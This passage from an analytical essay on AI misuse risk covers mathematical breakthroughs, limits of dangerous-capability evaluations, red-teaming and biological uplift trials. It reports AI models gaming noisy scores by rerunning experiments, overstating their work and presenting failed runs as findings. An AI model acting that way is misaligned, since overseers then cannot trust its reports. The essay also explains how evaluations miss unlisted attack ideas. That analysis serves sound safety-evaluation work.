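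Hindsight can also move the concept date earlier, because once a plan has worked, half-formed earlier versions start to look like the same plan. Samuel Byck's attempted hijacking in 1974 and the floppy disks of 1989 could both be counted this way. Accepting such forerunners makes missing ideas look rarer. Secrecy has the opposite effect, since the first private plan is usually older than the first one we know about.

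### Why six cases give no rate

We can't use the one-in-nine figure to estimate how often missing ideas hold back harmful uses in general. The nine uses weren't drawn at random, and even if they had been, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from under 1 per cent to 48 per cent. They also aren't independent. Gangs could threaten to publish files partly because they had already learned how to collect ransoms from encryption attacks, and the unattended AI attack used the same kind of tools as the previous year's campaign.

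The cases are strong evidence against the view that the idea usually comes last, since in several of them people had the idea years or decades before they could use it. They are also evidence against the view that ideas are never the obstacle. We can't tell from the table how often future harmful uses of AI will be delayed by the lack of an idea, and the answer may change anyway if AI systems can come up with such ideas too.

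### AI and the missing idea in mathematics

In all ten cases, as far as anyone knows, the idea came from a person. If AI systems can supply such ideas themselves, the time between a capability appearing and an idea for using it could shrink to almost nothing, and past lags would be a poor guide to future ones.

Mathematics gives the strongest evidence that AI models can supply a missing idea. A mathematician stuck on a famous problem usually lacks an idea, rather than raw materials, a payment system or a motive. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur between points. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days,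 mathematicians had solved other important problems with related techniques. If only an idea had been missing, we would expect this pattern of years without progress followed by rapid copying.

Many more results followed. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these results fully solve 63 per cent of the 372 and solve special cases of another 27 per cent. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

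Most of OpenAI's 372 results are proofs that settle a general statement. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples, or 21 per cent. The results would be less impressive if the models were only good at finding counterexamples, since one can find those by trying many possibilities.

The models may be recombining old ideas, but mathematicians do this too. Roman Sauer, for example, has several times used a construction from one field to solve problems in another. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says he found the same trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems "so different, they could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions "deeply creative".

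Whether this counts as true originality hardly matters for misuse, because an operational concept is usually a new combination of familiar things. When Maze threatened to publish its victims' files, it combined data theft, encryption and blackmail, all of which criminals already knew.

A more serious limit is that people had chosen the problems, so OpenAI's model did not have to notice that a question was worth asking. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins had missed that step for years, but they found an answer quickly once the conference invitation led them to the question. This limit should restrain an attacker less than it restrained them, because someone who already wants a particular result can ask a model how to get it.

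A mathematical idea also has to be developed before it becomes a workable plan. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson praises the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's papers but knows of no direct practical implications. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expects some to follow once people or AI models have understood the ideas and begun to apply them. That would be the ordinary lag from concept to use.

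### Weaker results in open-ended research

AI models do much worse when the goal is to invent something that works in practice. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to develop a new way of training language models that matched a recent human method they had not seen. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15 per cent of the human method's gains, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. It seems to have done so by copying earlier methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models described their work as more original and useful than it was.

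Owen and Bye then tried newer models whose training data probably described the human method, but these still failed to match it. Several navies similarly knew about carriers but had trouble making them work.

In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's standard for its own staff. A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to work that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

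This weakness is directly relevant to operational concepts. "Fire faster" is a promising direction, while firing by ranks is a procedure that a commander can order and watch soldiers carry out. A model that is good at suggesting directions but poor at devising procedures would give an attacker plenty of suggestions but few workable plans.

Biologists who tested Anthropic's models found something similar. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. In April 2026 it published a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. The tests included expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe what dangerous help a model can give. *Section 2* of an online summary of the card reports that at least twelve experts took part and gave the model's help a median rating of 2 out of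 4. The model saved them a good deal of time but did not consistently produce new insights.

Another page of that summary, *CB Threat Models*, reports that the model tended to suggest complicated approaches over practical ones and could not reliably tell workable plans from unworkable ones. In a trial with a catastrophic biological scenario, no participant produced a plan that experts considered both credible to carry out and much improved by the model.

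Later models made this conclusion harder to defend. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was still below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers who already had plenty of resources. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold, with "some uncertainty".

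An outside review by MCNAIR found that the verdict on Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on models failing to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice when people probed them. Looking for these is reasonable, but judging them is a matter of expert opinion, and a company has a commercial interest in finding that its own product is below a dangerous threshold. The verdict is decent evidence that models in 2026 could not replace the best specialists, but it is a poor guide to the models of 2027.

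### Quick, checkable feedback

The difference between mathematics and these other fields may come down to how quickly and cheaply a model can find out that it is wrong. Most new ideas fail. What a working idea costs therefore depends on testing as well as on invention:

cost per working idea = (cost of producing an idea + cost of testing it) ÷ share of ideas that work

OpenAI's model produced publishable results on about 9 per cent of the problems. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failure cost as much as a success, the total cost per publishable result, including failures, was about $1,100 to $11,000. This is cheap because testing a proof can cost very little. For 42 per cent of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

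Now suppose each test costs $50,000 and takes a month. With the same 9 per cent success rate, finding a working idea would cost more than half a million dollars on average, and would take most of a year if the tests had to run one after another. The model's ideas would be just as good, but much less useful to someone who needed a working one quickly.

Feedback also has to be hard to game. A proof checker gives a bad proof the same result every time, but the scores in Epoch's training task varied by chance, and each took a lot of computing. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until luck made a useless method look better. Fable 5 described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

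Quick feedback helps people use a model, and it also helps companies train one, because they can set the model millions of problems and reward right answers automatically. This makes quick feedback a plausible explanation for faster progress in mathematics, but comparing a few fields cannot prove it. Companies may have put more effort into mathematics, which also has an unusually complete written record for models to learn from. If those reasons matter more, progress could be just as fast in a field with slow feedback once companies turned their attention to it.

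### Cyberattacks and physical harm

Hacking is more like mathematics than like biology. An attacker learns within seconds whether an attempt to exploit a flaw worked, and software is easy to copy, so most of the failures can happen on the attacker's own copy, where the victim can't see them. Attackers may not even have to give a model the idea. The system that Google found in November 2026 was already discovering and exploiting flaws without a person. The wait for a new *technical* method could therefore become very short, and the lags of earlier decades are a poor guide.

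Live targets give worse feedback than copies, because a failed attempt may alert a defender, who can then block that route. Many criminal ideas also depend on how people respond. The 2019 change in ransomware worked because companies would pay to keep their files private, which no program could have confirmed in advance. Gangs had to learn it from victims, over days or weeks. This feedback is slower than a proof checker's but far quicker than waiting for a war, so it would be unwise to expect a long delay here either.

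Attackers usually get feedback much more slowly when the harm is physical. A test needs materials, equipment and skilled people, and it may injure the people running it or alert the police. The drug-design model showed that ideas are worth little without testing, since nobody made or tested any of its new molecules. A model that produced even more ideas would mostly give an attacker who couldn't test them a longer list of untested ideas.

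The dividing line, though, is how hard it is to test the result reliably, not whether the result is a physical object. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Engineers can simulate a circuit before they build it and often test it the same day. Better simulations or automated laboratories would make other physical designs easier to test, including some dangerous ones, and past lags would then be less reassuring for those designs too.

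AI may shorten lags more by supplying complements than by supplying ideas, since complements and organisation explain more of the delays in the table. Models can partly supply one complement, skill. Anthropic says rare expert talent is the limiting factor for novel weapons, and judges that Mythos 5.1 could already give someone with a basic technical background meaningful help with a known weapon. In September 2026 a single criminal used AI to plan and carry out a theft of login details that would usually have needed a larger group.

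A model can do some of the work for which an attacker once needed an organisation, though it cannot supply centrifuges or a payment network, or give anyone a motive. Mohammed waited more than two years for al-Qaeda to back his plan because he had nobody to carry it out, but someone whose plan needs only software may no longer have to persuade others to help.

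## What dangerous-capability evaluations leave out

AI companies build dangerous-capability evaluations around harms that somebody has already thought of. If attackers have not yet thought of a harmful use, the evaluators may not have either, in which case no test will cover it.

### From a threat model to a threshold

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published safety policies. One common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new safeguards.

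Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (updated April 2026) shows how a company gets from a list of harms to a threshold. The company first chooses which kinds of harm to consider, drawing on its staff's expertise and outside research. For misuse, it has chosen weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It then analyses the "main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm, and defines a *critical capability level* as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause such harm. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI.

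Evaluators then need tasks that represent those capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a set of tests for the cyberattack level that used eight challenges to measure four skills: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools, and operational security (avoiding detection). The model did not reach the level but crossed the alert threshold, a lower bar meant to warn the company that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses this threshold, Google DeepMind investigates further and usually adds safeguards.

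If a model reaches none of the levels, the company deems its risk acceptable because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute much to a severe scenario. That is reasonable for the scenarios the company has analysed, but the company is assuming that any others would require much the same capabilities.

Companies know their lists are incomplete. In the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI promised to keep searching for "unknown-unknowns". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* later added "research categories", such as nuclear and radiological risks, for which the company is still developing threat models and tests. OpenAI can add a new risk to these categories only after someone has thought of it.

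A company may also leave out a well-known harm. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered three threats: misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) found it odd that the report left out cyberattacks, though he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic had clearly considered cyberattacks, since it had itself disclosed the best-known campaign run by AI.

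### Goldstein and Sastry's stages

Goldstein and Sastry divide the assessment of a possible misuse into three stages. The first is *plausibility*, or whether the system can do the harmful thing even once. Companies usually test this by red-teaming.

At the second stage, *performance*, researchers measure how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the task, and whether it beats the tools attackers already have. In one experiment, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators' offices answered the AI-written letters only a few per cent less often than the human-written ones, so someone could probably use AI to fake public opinion. In another exercise, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Nobody checked whether they could have done as well with a search engine,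 so the exercise did not show that the chatbot helped.

*Observed use*, the third stage, concerns who misuses the system in practice, for what and how often. Actual misuse may differ from what researchers expected. In the 1980s, American government analysts worried that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide what they were doing.

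Before any of this, someone has to decide which misuses to assess, a step Goldstein and Sastry call Stage 0. They suggest asking experts, studying past incidents, checking existing lists of risks, considering policymakers' concerns, and looking for weak points in important systems. They do not review these methods in detail, and they acknowledge that "risk assessment is constrained by threat ideation" (thinking up possible threats).

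Most of these methods find misuses that someone has already described. Past incidents cannot include a misuse that nobody has tried, and policymakers tend to worry about misuses they have read about. Asking experts is more promising, but the experts at the drug-design company did not think of using their model to look for poisons until a conference invited them to speak.

### Adding up the risk

A simple formula shows what a gap in the list can do. For each operational concept, take the chance that somebody attempts it in a given year, the chance that the attempt succeeds with the model's help, and the harm a success would cause. Then

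risk = sum over all concepts of (chance of an attempt × chance of success × harm)

Dangerous-capability evaluations estimate how likely an attempt at misuse is to succeed, and only for the dangerous uses on the evaluators' list. They do not measure how likely anyone is to make an attempt.

The numbers below are invented and assume that every successful attack does the same harm, counted as 1. They cover two concepts on the list, which are widely known but seldom work, and one that the evaluators have missed.

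| Concept | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Risk now | Risk if the unlisted concept becomes well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, A | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Listed, B | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Unlisted | 0.02, rising to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 0.018 | 0.21 |

At first, the evaluators see a risk of 0.01 and miss 0.008, a little under half of the total. This error is substantial but tolerable if the total is small. Then somebody demonstrates the unlisted concept, and the chance of an attempt rises to 0.5. The total risk is now almost twelve times as high, and 95 per cent of it comes from a concept that no test covers. The model has not changed, so repeating every test would give the same scores.

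The example shows that such a jump is possible, but not that it is common. It also assumes that a method works just as well once everyone knows about it, which is not always true. The passengers on Flight 93, for example, fought back once they knew what the hijackers intended. If publicity also alerted defenders and cut the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.04, the unlisted concept would contribute 0.02 instead of 0.2. That is still two and a half times its contribution when hardly anyone knew about it.

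The factors are also not independent. Attackers are more likely to attempt attacks they expect to work, so a better model can raise the number of attempts as well as the success rate. The formula gives the total risk, including from attacks that would have succeeded without AI, rather than just the risk the model adds.

### Why evaluators must outdo attackers

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests can rule out misuse only if evaluators are better than attackers both at finding ways to do harm and at getting the model to help. They think evaluators could meet this standard in principle, but that evaluations at the time fell well short of it.

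Evaluators have some advantages over people who might misuse a model. They can use versions without safety training and train a model further on dangerous tasks to see how good it gets. These advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or somebody steals them. Even if the weights are secure, evaluators who can outdo an amateur may not match a government's specialists.

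Requiring evaluators to find every possible attack is stricter than necessary, because missing one matters little if it would do little harm or work equally well without AI. But evaluators cannot check whether this is true of attacks they have not thought of, so they have to find another way to argue that those attacks matter little.

Evaluations can also underestimate how well a model could carry out a dangerous use that they do test for. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Another team then built better software around the same model, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try again. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can show that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. The model had looked much less capable than it was because nobody had yet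 worked out this way of using it.

### Test scores and real cyberattacks

High scores can also mislead. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda (2025), then at the technology company Cisco, argue that a model's abilities alone don't show how dangerous it is. They want researchers also to consider whether attackers would use those abilities and how much damage they would do with them. Attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts their costs, lets them reach many more victims, needs little expertise or gets past existing defences.

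The FBI saw no notable increase in reports of fraudulent emails in 2023, even though studies had shown that language models write convincing ones and ChatGPT had been released in November 2022. An industry group recorded a gradual rise in attacks until March 2023 and then a sharp fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. The difficulty of writing convincing emails was probably not what had limited the number of attacks.

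The studies may also have tested the wrong skill. Cormac Herley, whose work Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite, argues that some fraudsters deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a model that writes more convincing emails would be of little use to those fraudsters.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 requests for help with technical tasks that attackers commonly need done, mostly phrased to seem innocent. Three leading models of 2024 agreed to help at least 90 per cent of the time, and the two best answered just over half of the requests correctly. Despite these scores, the researchers rated the risk as only moderate, because such help made familiar work somewhat faster, did not let attackers reach many more victims, and was of little use to a complete novice.

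That judgement was sensible for the chatbots of 2024, but it would be a poor guide to the AI agents of 2026, which can do much of the work of an attack themselves. The researchers did warn that models might soon offer more worrying combinations of abilities. They also recommend estimating the likelihood and impact of a misuse before building a test for it. This would save effort, but it could worsen the gap in the example above, because a concept that hardly anyone knows about would look unlikely and might never get a test.

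They acknowledge a related objection, that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become threatening, so researchers should track many of them as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. This is true, but it is a better argument for doing less research on fraudulent emails than for testing only what attackers already do.

### General skills and safety margins

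An evaluation can be useful even if nobody has thought of every attack, because different attacks need many of the same skills. A model that cannot write working code or carry out a long plan will be bad at most kinds of hacking, including kinds that nobody has imagined. Google DeepMind therefore considers reasoning, tool use and other abilities that matter in several domains.

In the example above, suppose that tests of general skills could show that no concept of this kind would succeed more than 2 per cent of the time. The unlisted concept would then add at most 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to the risk, instead of 0.2, even if it became well known. Evaluators could set this limit without knowing what the concept was.

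This defence works best for weak models, because little can be ruled out from the scores of a model that is good at everything the tests measure. Developers already face this problem. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". At about the same time, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

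Low scores on these evaluations are also less reassuring than they look, because a good plan for using a tool can make a difficult skill unnecessary. The spies of 2025, for example, made up for a weak model by directing it themselves. Ransomware gangs that threatened to publish stolen files did not need better encryption.

Safety margins allow for some of this. Goldstein and Sastry suggest treating a misuse as plausible if the model almost manages it and could succeed with further training or better tools. Evaluators can use past improvements of this kind to decide how large the margin should be. But a margin large enough for GPT-4 Turbo would have had to allow for a fourteenfold rise in the success rate.

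A margin also applies only to abilities that somebody measures. It can still help indirectly against a dangerous use that nobody listed, because a model that crosses an alert threshold usually gets more safeguards. Better protection against theft of the model, for instance, helps regardless of what the thief planned to do with it. Monitoring users helps less, because the monitors have to recognise a dangerous use when they see it.

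### Searching for what the list lacks

A company can ask testers to find any serious harm that the model makes possible, instead of giving them set tasks. Unlike repeating the old tests, this open-ended red-teaming could uncover a new way to misuse the model before an attacker uses it.

How well this testing works depends on who takes part. Goldstein and Sastry note that a company's own staff know its models best but may all think alike. Staff may also avoid testing unusual misuses if they believe the company wants to release a product. Outside experts bring more varied knowledge, though confidentiality agreements might discourage them from speaking up. Companies could reward whoever finds the most serious risks, as software firms already do for security flaws. They can also use AI models as testers, which is cheap, but models in 2026 are still better at suggesting approaches than at judging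 which plans would work.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from an American government agency, warns that testers may lack the time, equipment or rare expertise that a real attacker would have. Some attacks would also be too dangerous or unethical to rehearse. Red-teamers are therefore more likely to find new ways to misuse AI in hacking than in biology.

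Evaluators can't easily know when they have searched thoroughly enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a useful kind of target, which is for the company's own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public reward programmes combined. This is close to Barnett and Thiergart's requirement that evaluators outdo attackers, and the company can check it by counting the workarounds each group finds. But the target covers ways to make a model comply, not new ideas for using it, which are much harder to count.

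Identifying a dangerous use is only a first step. American aviation analysts had listed suicide hijacking as a possibility before 2001 but judged it unlikely. Testers would also need to work out what a plan requires and how to recognise preparations for it.

### Learning from real misuse

Companies can also add tests based on what attackers actually do. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons development, none of which was among the three threats in the company's risk report a month earlier. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical, but unusual cases are the most useful for finding threats missing from a list.

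New tests of this kind can be quick to add. *FUSE* is designed to let researchers plug in a separate module for each kind of danger without changing the rest of the procedure. *FUSE* notes that its coverage "depends entirely on the modules supplied", so somebody still has to identify the danger.

Observed misuse always comes too late to prevent the first attack. That may be acceptable for fraud or ransomware, where a quick response to the first case protects the many other potential victims, but not for an attack that could kill thousands of people the first time. The evidence also comes mostly from models that companies can monitor, and hardly any of it involves the newest ones. Only one case in Anthropic's report, which concerned illicit copying, involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models.

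### Estimating attempts and harm

Quantitative risk models are meant to include the factors that evaluations leave out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, the researchers estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. They start with the risk without AI, then estimate how each factor would change as AI models score higher on two hacking tests. They found that the AI of 2025 already increased the risk for seven of the nine kinds of attack, and that no single factor explained most of the increase.

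Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the attacks. They disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the other numbers have no such limit. But the difference also suggests that evaluations measure the part of the risk that people already understand best. For the other attacks, the researchers relied on estimates by language models, which were often lower than the experts'. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

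The model at least makes people state what they believe about attempts and harm, so that others can see where they disagree. But like other methods, it leaves out any attack that nobody involved thought of. The researchers drew up the nine attacks in its total with the help of four security experts. They could add an allowance for unlisted attacks, based on how often attackers have surprised evaluators in the past, but there are still too few cases to say how large it should be.

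### When to test again

If a new way of using an old model can make it more dangerous, companies need to reassess models after releasing them. Google DeepMind decides whether a later version of a model needs another full assessment mainly by checking whether its abilities have improved. This check would miss a new way to misuse a model whose abilities haven't changed. The company also monitors how people use its models and may revise its assessment in response, which would help if it notices the misuse.

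Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report on all its publicly available models every three to six months, and it must explain how it chose which threats to assess. A regular schedule suits this problem better because the company has to reassess a model even if it hasn't changed. But repeating the same tests would add little. The reviewers would have to find out what attackers and researchers have learned to do with the model since the last report, and try those methods.

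Reassessment also has to lead to action. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw it within days. But once people have downloaded a model, its developer can only warn them, so the search for unlisted concepts needs to be most thorough before a model is released for download.

### Keeping findings confidential

Keeping a new concept confidential can give a company time to add safeguards before the concept spreads. In the example, suppose evaluators discover the unlisted concept in private and add safeguards that cut its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.02. Its contribution to the risk falls from 0.008 to 0.0004. If the concept gets out later, its contribution rises to 0.01, compared with 0.2 without the safeguards. Publishing the concept first would have increased attempts before the safeguards were ready.

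Secrecy makes it harder for others to check the work, and it may keep other companies from learning that their models have the same problem. Governments can help with both. NIST suggests that governments study the most sensitive misuses in classified settings, and they also hold closely guarded weapons knowledge that AI companies may lack.

Anthropic's policy is a compromise under which the company may remove dangerous details from a published risk report but has to disclose each cut and try to give a brief reason. When outside reviewers take part, they see almost everything and publish their opinion, including whether the cuts were justified. However, the policy automatically requires such a review only if the model could greatly speed up AI research and the cuts prevent readers from judging the risk for themselves. A model could enable a serious new kind of misuse well before it could speed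 up research that much. The policy would then require an outside review only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares oversight of its risk decisions with the board, asked for one, and that review could be private.

Reviewers who see confidential material can still disagree in public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on unpublished Anthropic documents and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. That review covered automated research, not misuse, but reviewers could similarly tell the public whether a company's list of threats was too short without revealing what was missing.

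## What uplift studies hold fixed

Uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, but the organisers usually tell both groups what to do. Such a trial can't show whether anyone would have thought of the task unprompted. If a lack of ideas holds attackers back, that is a serious gap. It may matter less in biology, where researchers have run several uplift trials, because practical skill and materials could be the bigger obstacles.

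### What a trial estimates

"Uplift" sounds like a property of a model, but a trial measures something narrower. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends replacing the phrase "human uplift study" with a statement of four things: the AI system, the outcome, the people taking part and the comparison. The trial then estimates

effect = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

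on the assigned task and within the time allowed. If novices succeed 5 points more often after eight weeks with a chatbot, we learn little about what biologists could do with it in a year.

The organisers randomly choose who gets the AI, so the two groups are otherwise alike on average, and comparing them can't show the effect of anything both receive. If everyone receives the same plan, the trial can't measure how much difference it makes to think of that plan, or whether the AI would have suggested it.

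### Attack plans on paper

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early controlled trial that RAND published in 2024 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were (p = 0.64), but with so few teams, only a very large effect would have shown up. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

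Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial on a model that Amazon had not yet released. They recruited 527 people with a little scientific training, about 140 of them for biology. Some planned with a search engine, some with the model, and others with a search engine on the first day and the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

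Gupta and colleagues called an effect "material" only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale, the rise was statistically significant, and both held for new plans and for revised ones. The effect was not material for biology, but it was for radiological weapons, so Amazon added safeguards and tested the model again. A finding of "no material uplift" does not mean that the model was no help, because a model that helped people a great deal with new plans but not with revised ones would still get that result.

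Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the most recent of these trials. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a known pandemic virus. Ten used Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person earned about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's points.

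Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion by itself, because it had no group without AI. It is better evidence on the narrower question of whether Beam is more dangerous than a model already in circulation, but that evidence is still weak because the trial had 20 people and its result was not statistically significant.

Anthropic used participants with more expertise to test Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026. Each of five teams had a biologist with a PhD, an operational expert and a skilled AI user, and had to construct a scenario with catastrophic potential. The teams reported moderate to high help with most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. All five teams had the model, so their rating of its help is an impression rather than a measured difference from teams without it.

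### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Written plans don't show whether anyone could carry them out. In the summer of 2025, the American non-profit Active Site asked 153 novices to complete tasks in a real laboratory that stand in for making a virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this the largest and longest trial of its kind.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by about 2.6.

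The organisers planned the trial around success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports predictions collected before the trial from 77 people, including virologists and forecasters with strong records. The forecasts were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it, so most of these people expected the tasks to be easier and the AI to be more useful than the trial found.

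Results on individual tasks and steps were more favourable to AI. Among people who had it, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of those who didn't, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. By pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. A modest benefit seems likely, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

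Tests done on a computer have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered biology questions or did programming tasks, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such numbers directly with laboratory results. The two kinds of study measure different outcomes, such as answering a question about cells and keeping cells alive.

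The laboratory trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the trial ended. By December 2026 those models were several generations old. The leading models were then Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and no one has yet reported a trial of similar size on how novices do in a laboratory with models like these.

### Plan A and plan B

All five trials made some choices for their participants, but they differed in which ones.

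| Trial | What the organisers supplied | What participants had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | The aim of a biological attack | The plan |
| Active Site | The tasks, the laboratory and a stock of materials | The methods, and which materials to use |
| Gupta and colleagues | An imaginary attacker, a weapon, a target and a budget | How to carry out the attack, on paper |
| Anthropic | The aim and a ready-made team | The scenario, including the type of weapon |
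| Reflection AI | The virus and the goal of recreating it | The written plan |

Gupta and colleagues list the stages of a biological attack, beginning with three choices: the kind of weapon, the agent and the target. A new idea would matter most at these three stages, and the organisers completed all of them for the participants.

The error this causes can go either way. Suppose that there are two ways to cause the same harm, with these invented success rates:

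| Plan | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which the trial assigns | 5% | 6% | 1 point |
| B, which is feasible only with AI | 0% | 20% | 20 points |

The trial measures an uplift of 1 percentage point. But an attacker who knows both plans would use A without AI and B with it, so AI raises their chance of success by 15 points, from 5 to 20 per cent. The trial's figure is accurate for attackers who know only plan A. It is too high for attackers who would have thought of neither plan, because the organisers gave participants the idea.

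Assigning plan B would not solve the problem. The trial would then measure an uplift of 20 points. That is too high even for attackers who know B, because without AI they could try A instead.

The average effect therefore depends on how many attackers know each plan. Suppose that half of them know plan A and 2 per cent also know plan B:

average effect = 0.48 × 1 + 0.02 × 15 = 0.78 points

The trial's answer of 1 point is close, but only by luck. If everyone who knows plan A then learns of plan B, the average rises to 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points, the same kind of jump as in the risk sum for evaluations. Repeating the trial with the same model would still give 1 point.

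AI could also suggest plan B itself. Suppose it does so for one in ten of the users who know only plan A. The whole group's average success rate with AI is then 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 7.4 per cent, 2.4 points higher than without AI. A trial that tells everyone to follow plan A can't detect 1.4 of those points.

Anthropic's trial suggests that this extra effect was small for mid-2026 models. All five teams chose the same general type of weapon, and the company judged Mythos 5 to be weak at open-ended ideation. But the trial had no teams working without AI, so we can't tell whether the model narrowed the teams' choices or they would have chosen the same type anyway.

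### Skill, materials and motive

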